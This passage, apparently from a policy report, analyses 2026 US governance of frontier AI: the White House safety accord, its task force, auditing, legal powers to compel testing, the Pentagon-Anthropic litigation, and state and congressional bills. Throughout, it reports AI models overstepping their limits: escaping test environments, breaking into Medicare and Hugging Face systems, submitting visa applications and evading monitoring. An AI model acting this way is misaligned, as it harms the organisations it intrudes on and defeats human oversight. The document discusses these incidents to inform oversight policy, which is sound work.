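Other companies besides OpenAI had incidents too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

### What the six companies signed

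The accord's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, though researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than any human. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the term in this broader sense. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The accord's commitments concern frontier models, including those that companies already sell.

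Under the accord, companies that train and deploy such models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also makes sure that its models don't hack into or otherwise enter systems in unintended ways.
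2. An internal team. Its staff check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator. This outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company acts on them.

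Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk also signed, for xAI according to Mascellino and for SpaceX according to the White House's later statement. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, isn't among the six, and neither is any Chinese developer.

The first layer fills a gap because it covers training, which is when the Medicare breach happened. Executive Order 14409 deals mainly with models close to release, and so, as far as anyone outside knows, does the unpublished August framework. But the first layer's wording is broad enough that a company could describe almost any monitoring as a control.

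The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. At the same event, the vice president supported working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and some senators have called for compulsory standards.

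### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor. Ruberry lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members, so Sacks, who did the most to stop the May order, is now helping to decide what follows it.

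The task force adopted its charter on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It must also report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government is responsible for.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Cairncross, who had already helped revive the June order, therefore has a direct role in overseeing the companies' promises. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders also decided to ask the president's science advisers to study the dangers of AI. The study is to cover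 cyber threats, including those to essential services; biological and other dual-use dangers; and how developers control and answer for their models.

The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but they announced no penalty. According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg, they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

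The reporting system could give officials a much better idea of how often models escape their tests, but it might have helped Australia less. Michael's system is meant to warn the US government, and it is unclear whether officials would pass a warning on to a foreign victim. Even with immediate reporting, the developer in the Medicare case would have had nothing to report until August, because it did not know about the breach before then.

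Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no visible role in the task force. This omission is strange because CISA works with essential services and jointly leads the classified benchmark. The task force can still consult CISA, but CISA had no announced part in designing the warning system, even though its staff would have to warn a water company about an escaped model.

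### The deadlines of December 3

The accord set no dates. The task force's leaders met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on a timetable, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
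| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Four weeks is enough time to hire an auditor, but probably not to choose one carefully. The order of the steps is also awkward, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. Its board committee could then meet to review compliance on the day those standards take effect, with almost no record of how well they work. The meeting is also only an aim, so a company could miss it without breaking its commitment.

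All these dates fall before the task force's February deadline, so the companies will write their first standards before the government has decided what it wants from them. This has some advantages, since the companies know their own systems best and officials can learn from six different attempts, but it also lets each company set a standard it already meets.

### What would an auditor check?

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of an AI company that auditors can examine. They can test the model and its safeguards, the technical systems around it (such as access limits, logs and monitoring), or the company's governance, meaning who makes decisions and how problems reach the board. The paper is about internal audit, which reports to the company's board and may be outsourced, but external auditors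 must also choose which levels to cover.

In OpenAI's case, testing the models alone would have confirmed that they were good at hacking, which OpenAI was already trying to measure. Auditors reviewing its systems might have examined whether a model could escape through Artifactory, or why nobody noticed the Medicare breach for 55 days. Auditors reviewing its governance could have asked who decides when to tell a victim, and how quickly.

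Outsiders have mostly worked at the first level. Developers commission specialist organisations to test models for dangerous abilities, and some hold general security certificates. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered company-wide controls. The checks also largely left out the use of unreleased models inside the company, although both of OpenAI's breaches involved such models. Because the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, a company could arguably meet the December deadline by naming a firm that already tests its models, which would add very little to existing checks.

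Neither the accord nor the December timetable includes a common audit standard. One company's rules might require staff to review suspicious activity within an hour, while another's might allow a month. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies follow their own rules, although a model that escaped from the second could do far more damage before anyone noticed. A common standard would set minimum requirements for isolating tests, monitoring agents and notifying victims.

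There are no published rules on auditors' independence either. Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it, and nothing announced so far limits the other business an auditor may do with its client or protects it from dismissal after an unwelcome finding. In the US, auditors of public companies' accounts work under rules on these matters. An auditor needs technical access to do a good job, but every outsider who sees a developer's code or logs is another possible source of leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting this risk by giving auditors different levels of access, or by having them work in a secure "clean room". They also note that companies can keep more information inside by using their own staff, though this makes the audit less independent.

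The timetable doesn't set a deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor in December and have no findings a year later. It also doesn't specify how often to repeat the audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. They argue for checking different things at different intervals, because a test of a model goes out of date much faster than a review of the board.

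Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that ignored the timetable would risk embarrassment and the White House's anger. Those are real pressures on companies that saw what happened to Anthropic in June, but they depend on how officials feel about a particular company, and they work only if someone notices the missed deadline. The listed commitments don't include publishing the audit or naming the auditor.

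OpenAI set a better example after the Hugging Face breach. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, and said they would publish the terms of their engagement, the scope of their work and their findings. If all six companies agreed to the same, outsiders could at least see what each auditor had examined and what it had left out.

### A voluntary warning about cryptography

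On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that British officials briefed by the US confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit, the findings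 do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

This is a good example of voluntary notice working. Officials had time to brief an ally before the public announcement, and on December 2 the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Early warning is more valuable for a weak algorithm than for a flaw in one program, because the algorithm may have to be replaced in a great many products.

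Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to tell the government about their discovery is much weaker evidence that companies will report their own failures. The companies had little to lose, because the discovery was impressive and had harmed nobody, and they rely on secure cryptography themselves. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to admit that its model had broken into a government website and that its staff had missed the break-in for weeks. The task force's reporting system will depend mostly on admissions like that one.

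The disclosure doesn't show that the new system works, either, since there is no public evidence that the companies used it. They may instead have called contacts at the NSA or CAISI, as they could have before the accord. It is also hard to judge how quickly they reported. The NSA's warning suggests that officials knew at least three days before the public, but the gap between the discovery and the first call to the government matters more.

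## What US law lets the government require of developers

No federal statute requires developers to submit new AI models for government testing before release. Officials who want to compel a developer must therefore rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as wartime production, dual-use exports or military purchasing. These laws give reasonable support for compulsory reporting, but much less for compulsory testing or preclearance. An order to cut off access to a model may have a firmer legal basis than a testing requirement, even though it is more drastic, at least when the users are foreign.

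### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. It can direct the NSA to build a benchmark or agencies to stop buying a product. But it can impose a duty on a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

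Guidance and voluntary testing, including the early access in Executive Order 14409, avoid this problem because they impose no duty on developers.

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The strongest legal basis for compulsory reporting is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The reporting duties Biden imposed relied on Title VII of the Act. Section 705 of that title allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony to help administer the Act. The president can also use these powers to study whether American industry can support the country's defence. A company that wilfully refuses to comply can face criminal penalties.

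Critics doubt that this power extends to routine safety reporting. A typical survey might ask makers of rocket motors how many they could build in a war, whereas Commerce's proposed rule would have questioned AI developers every quarter, with no end date, partly to learn whether their products were dangerous. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation called this an inappropriate use of emergency powers that threatened companies' proprietary information. But *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the Act reaches well beyond military equipment and could have substantial uses in AI.

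Some of Commerce's questions fitted the Act better than others. The military uses frontier models, so the government has an obvious defence interest in knowing who is training them and whether foreign spies could steal the weights. A demand for every red-team result is harder to justify as a study of industrial capacity. No court ruled on this, because Trump revoked Biden's order before Commerce had finished the rule.

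A new rule would also need the Defense Production Act (DPA) to be in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) noted in August that most of the DPA's powers were due to expire on September 30. A House committee had voted 41–0 for a bill to extend them by five years, but the Senate had no matching bill. Officials can still use these powers only if Congress has since renewed them.

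### Could the same Act compel a test?

The power to inspect a company's property might, if read very broadly, extend to a model's weights. But a court could well doubt that an "inspection" includes spending weeks trying to make a model break into a simulated network.

Title I of the Act is more forceful. It lets the government have its orders filled first, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate goods and services. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its model Claude without restrictions on military use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explained that the government's case is strongest when it wants a product the company already sells. Its case is weaker when it wants something new, because the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't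 supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

An agency could probably use Title I to get an ordinary account quickly, but it can simply buy one. Testers learn more from an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards removed, and developers don't normally sell either. If the developer already has such a version, officials could argue that they are asking for an existing item. Their argument is much weaker if the developer would have to retrain the model to produce it. Rozenshtein compared forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts.

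Preclearance would stretch Title I even further. The president's power to allocate goods might in theory include deciding who gets a new model. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the president must first find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Computing power may be scarce in this sense, but it would be hard to call a model scarce, because customers don't use it up.

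### Export controls and the June order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The same controls apply to sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule, as it did in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. The Act also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute usually used to challenge agencies in court, so a developer would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

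This makes export control the fastest way to restrict a model, but it is unclear whether the rules cover ordinary use of a model over the internet. A foreign customer who asks Claude a question receives text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce has traditionally not treated letting someone run software on an American server as exporting it. Commerce would have a better case if the model's answer contained controlled technical information. Because the June directive to Anthropic is unpublished, outsiders can't tell which legal theory Commerce used, and Anthropic's users regained access before a court could rule on the question.

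Under such an order, a developer could keep serving Americans only if it checked the nationality of every user, including the employees of its business customers. A licence requirement for foreigners can therefore work as preclearance for everyone, as it did when Anthropic switched off both models.

Export controls are weakest for open-weight models. Commerce's rules generally exclude technology and software that are already public, and a January 2025 rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Commerce can separately restrict technology from foreign adversaries, including China, and used this power in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. A similar ban could stop an American company from offering a Chinese model as a service.

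### How courts now read old statutes

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Under the separate major questions doctrine, they also expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein noted that the court had recently relied on this doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

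A rule requiring government approval for every frontier model would very likely raise a major question, and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about production, would be a poor basis for it. Requiring about 15 companies to fill out a quarterly questionnaire is a much smaller claim of authority. These doctrines also matter less where Congress explicitly gave the president discretion, as it did in much of the Defense Production Act and export control law. Judges also still give weight to officials' views on national security.

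### Is a model a form of speech?

Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment. In the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that source code can be expression and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before someone may speak. Courts almost always reject prior restraints. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no new ruling on the question followed. Developers can still cite the panel's reasoning, but because the opinion was withdrawn, no court has to follow it.

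The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of model weights that way. A model's answers look much more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Developers can argue instead that training is a series of editorial choices. Rozenshtein called this question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic selection of content as expression, but several justices questioned how far the principle extends.

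The government's best reply is that it wants to regulate what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted this argument when it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. The program was speech, but the ban targeted its function. The government could offer a similar defence of a rule limited to a model's ability to break into computers.

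The procedure would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to justify a ban promptly before a judge. If courts treated the release of a model as speech, a compulsory version of today's system would probably fail that test, because the benchmark is secret and Executive Order 14409 provides no appeal. Preclearance would be much more likely to pass if it had published criteria, a firm deadline and a quick hearing.

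### Trade secrets and searches

Testers may learn a developer's most valuable secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them or uses them to help a rival. But a company that submits data in return for permission to sell, knowing that the agency may disclose it, can't claim compensation later. Because the normal remedy is money, a developer could rarely use a trade-secret claim to stop a test.

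The court later narrowed the second part of that ruling. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government couldn't take part of farmers' raisin crops without payment as a condition of letting them sell the rest. The court reasoned that permission to sell raisins, unlike permission to sell a hazardous pesticide, was not a special benefit. A model that can take over a company's network is easier to compare to the pesticide, though its developer would point out that most customers use it to write emails and code.

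Compelled access might also be a search under the Fourth Amendment. Inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the private parts of a business. Industries with a long history of close regulation, such as gun dealing and mining, are an exception, but AI development has no such history. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Congress could mostly fix this problem by letting developers challenge a demand for access before they face a penalty. The objection doesn't apply to testing a product that anyone can buy, because officials don't need access to the company to do that.

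### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can get much of what it wants from developers without regulatory power, by choosing what it buys. On March 9, 2026, Anthropic filed two lawsuits over the limits of that choice against the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the background. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Hegseth gave it three days to agree, threatening otherwise to either declare it a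 supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude. Rozenshtein observed that these threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, whose challenges go to different courts:

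| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Broadest act covered | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

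Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that § 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo dated March 2, after Hegseth had announced the decision. On March 4, the memo's author, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his authority, and she left the government free to end its contracts lawfully.

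The D.C. Circuit judged the other designation under the broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority saw no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's views on regulation, because the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. It also held that the need for speed justified excluding Anthropic before giving it a chance to respond. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law to cover only deliberate subversion by deception.

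The two courts also assessed Claude's risk differently. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The D.C. Circuit answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use models that stay "trapped in amber". Both points are true, but the D.C. Circuit's applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

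The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it, and Lin noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its record why those tests would miss a hidden bias. It might have had a good explanation, since ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. A serious assessment would have examined that possibility and whether it was more likely at Anthropic than at its rivals.

For now the 2018-law designation stands. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them, but is narrower than the boycott that Lin struck down. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The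 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was about how the military may use a model, but the ruling could also affect testing. The Pentagon can already make a safety test a condition of its contracts. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, a developer that openly restricts what testers may do with its model might also face a national security label. That would extend the ruling, because the court relied on Anthropic's control over how Claude works, and refusing a test is not obviously "manipulation".

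### How a voluntary test becomes hard to refuse

Purchasing decisions put pressure even on developers that have never received a threat. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out of the review in Executive Order 14409 may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Other customers, such as banks, can add to the pressure. Federal guidance from 2023 describes how regulators expect banks to manage the risks of outside suppliers. If bank examiners began to ask whether a supplier's model had been through government testing, a developer that wanted to sell to banks would have a strong reason to take part, even though no rule required it.

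Lawsuits can also put pressure on developers, though more slowly. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and courts often look at industry practice to decide what is reasonable. Ropes & Gray cautioned that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care. For example, if a hospital sued a developer after an attack, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the developer had skipped a test that its main rivals took. NIST's public drafts are better suited to this use than the White House framework or the NSA's benchmark, because a jury can't easily compare a company's conduct with a withheld document.

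Officials can also ask a developer to restrict a model, as they did when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Such a request is normally lawful, but in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. This limit is weaker in practice than in law, because a developer would have to show both coercion and an effect on protected speech, and be willing to sue an agency that may be its customer.

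### What California and New York require

States can impose duties on developers without these borrowed powers, because their legislatures have general authority to protect public safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

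Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow and focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so OpenAI's Medicare breach, which apparently hurt nobody, may well have fallen outside it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to the California law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. Both laws require developers to report incidents and publish safety plans, but neither state tests models itself or requires approval before release.

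The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. A conflict with a federal statute is difficult to argue while Congress has no statute on the safety of frontier models. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting duties, developers would lose a legal obligation to disclose serious incidents, and the federal government would still depend mainly on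 developers' promises.

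## Where intervention should stop: the competing views

People who agree that frontier models are dangerously good at hacking still disagree about what the government should do. Some would have it act only after someone breaks an existing law. Others would have officials test models, with or without the developer's consent, and some would let officials block a release. Companies and their critics are not always on opposite sides. OpenAI has proposed a federal law, and at least one safety group that wants binding government standards has praised a bill that leaves much of the checking to private firms.

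### Enforcing the laws that exist

ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, argued for relying on existing law in a March letter to a congressional subcommittee. It said that federal and state laws already forbid harmful conduct and that none exempts AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which in ACT's view include misleading claims about safety and failing to reduce foreseeable risks. Under this approach, the government would publish guidance, prosecute hackers and punish companies that deceived or endangered their customers.

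The approach has the advantage that officials don't have to predict which models will be dangerous and can't use control over releases to reward friends. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the White House's unpublished framework seemed likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. David Sacks had similar fears about the May draft. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia's case for open-weight models is also an argument against delaying releases.

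But many hackers live in countries that won't extradite them, and existing law deals badly with accidents. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended its models to break into Hugging Face. A victim can sue only after the damage is done and only if it finds out whose model was responsible, which Hugging Face didn't know when it announced the breach.

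### Testing with the developer's consent

Executive Order 14409 is the main example of voluntary testing. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* relays a Politico report that White House officials had split into three camps. Sacks wanted to put innovation first, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn the models into weapons. Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models, and the signed order largely follows their plan. Anthropic called the order "an important step", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right".

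The best argument for voluntary testing is practical. Testers need an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, and engineers who can explain odd results. A willing developer can provide all of these within days, but a compelled one may provide only what the law requires. Officials can also replace a voluntary test as soon as it no longer suits newer models, without writing a new regulation. A wrong result does limited damage because the developer can still sell its model, which matters while the tests remain as uncertain as they are now.

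Congress could give this arrangement a firmer legal basis while keeping it voluntary. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and three colleagues reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act for this purpose, though Cantwell has since asked for considerably more than the bill offers. The bill would authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards and set up testbeds with the national laboratories, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*.

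### Compulsory standards, audits and reports

On September 16, 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked Congress to have the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. It also asked for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models, both before developers use them internally and before they release them. The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary promises but objected that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

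Cantwell published six principles for governing frontier AI on October 7. They call for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). Six days later, she and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

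*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the senators' letter calls for the Commerce centre to lead the writing of measurable safety standards, which would also cover the places where companies train, test and internally use their models. The centre, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would become federal test sites. Officials there would check whether models can carry out cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or escape from a test environment. Universities and qualified private firms would also test models.

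The senators based their request on incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped, evaded monitoring or otherwise misbehaved. Companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands" of these cases, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That count is a poor measure of severity because it includes any "unexpected" action as well as serious break-ins. The priorities in the committee's release are milder than Cantwell's own principles. They concern writing standards and building the capacity to test, and don't specify what would happen to a company that refused.

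OpenAI accepts some compulsion in exchange for facing one set of rules instead of several. In June it proposed a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would adopt the rules in California, New York and Illinois state laws and override those laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The California and New York laws require safety plans and incident reports, so OpenAI was asking for duties that the June executive order doesn't contain.

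Another proposal, from a group whose letter Godoy reported for Reuters, would make companies pass a compulsory review before they could win government contracts. It would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn $500 million from AI.

### Permission first, or a power to halt

Preclearance and a power to halt both let officials keep a model from customers. Preclearance keeps the model off the market until officials approve it, while a power to halt leaves it on sale unless they step in and justify stopping it. An underfunded agency would therefore block too much under preclearance and too little with a power to halt.

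Preclearance makes the most sense for harm that cannot be undone, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model. It also protects a cautious developer from losing customers to a hasty one, since both have to wait. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked for such a system in May. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks more narrowly for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause a model in the most serious cases.

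A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), comes fairly close to preclearance. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers that didn't take part couldn't deploy their models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that violations would cost at least $1 million a day and that the tests would inform later licensing procedures.

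The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Representative Ted Lieu. Lieu, a Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

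### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in Congress

The most developed bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines mandatory audits with a limited power to halt. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Trahan's office describes the bill's three tiers in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Every developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its deployment. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a government-licensed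 verifier to assess them continuously.

The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. This standard is rather loose, because two verifiers could agree on how well a model hacks and still disagree about the value of its benefits.

A verifier that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court.

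The June directive to Anthropic remains unpublished, whereas an order under the bill would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The bill would also make such orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could perhaps still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

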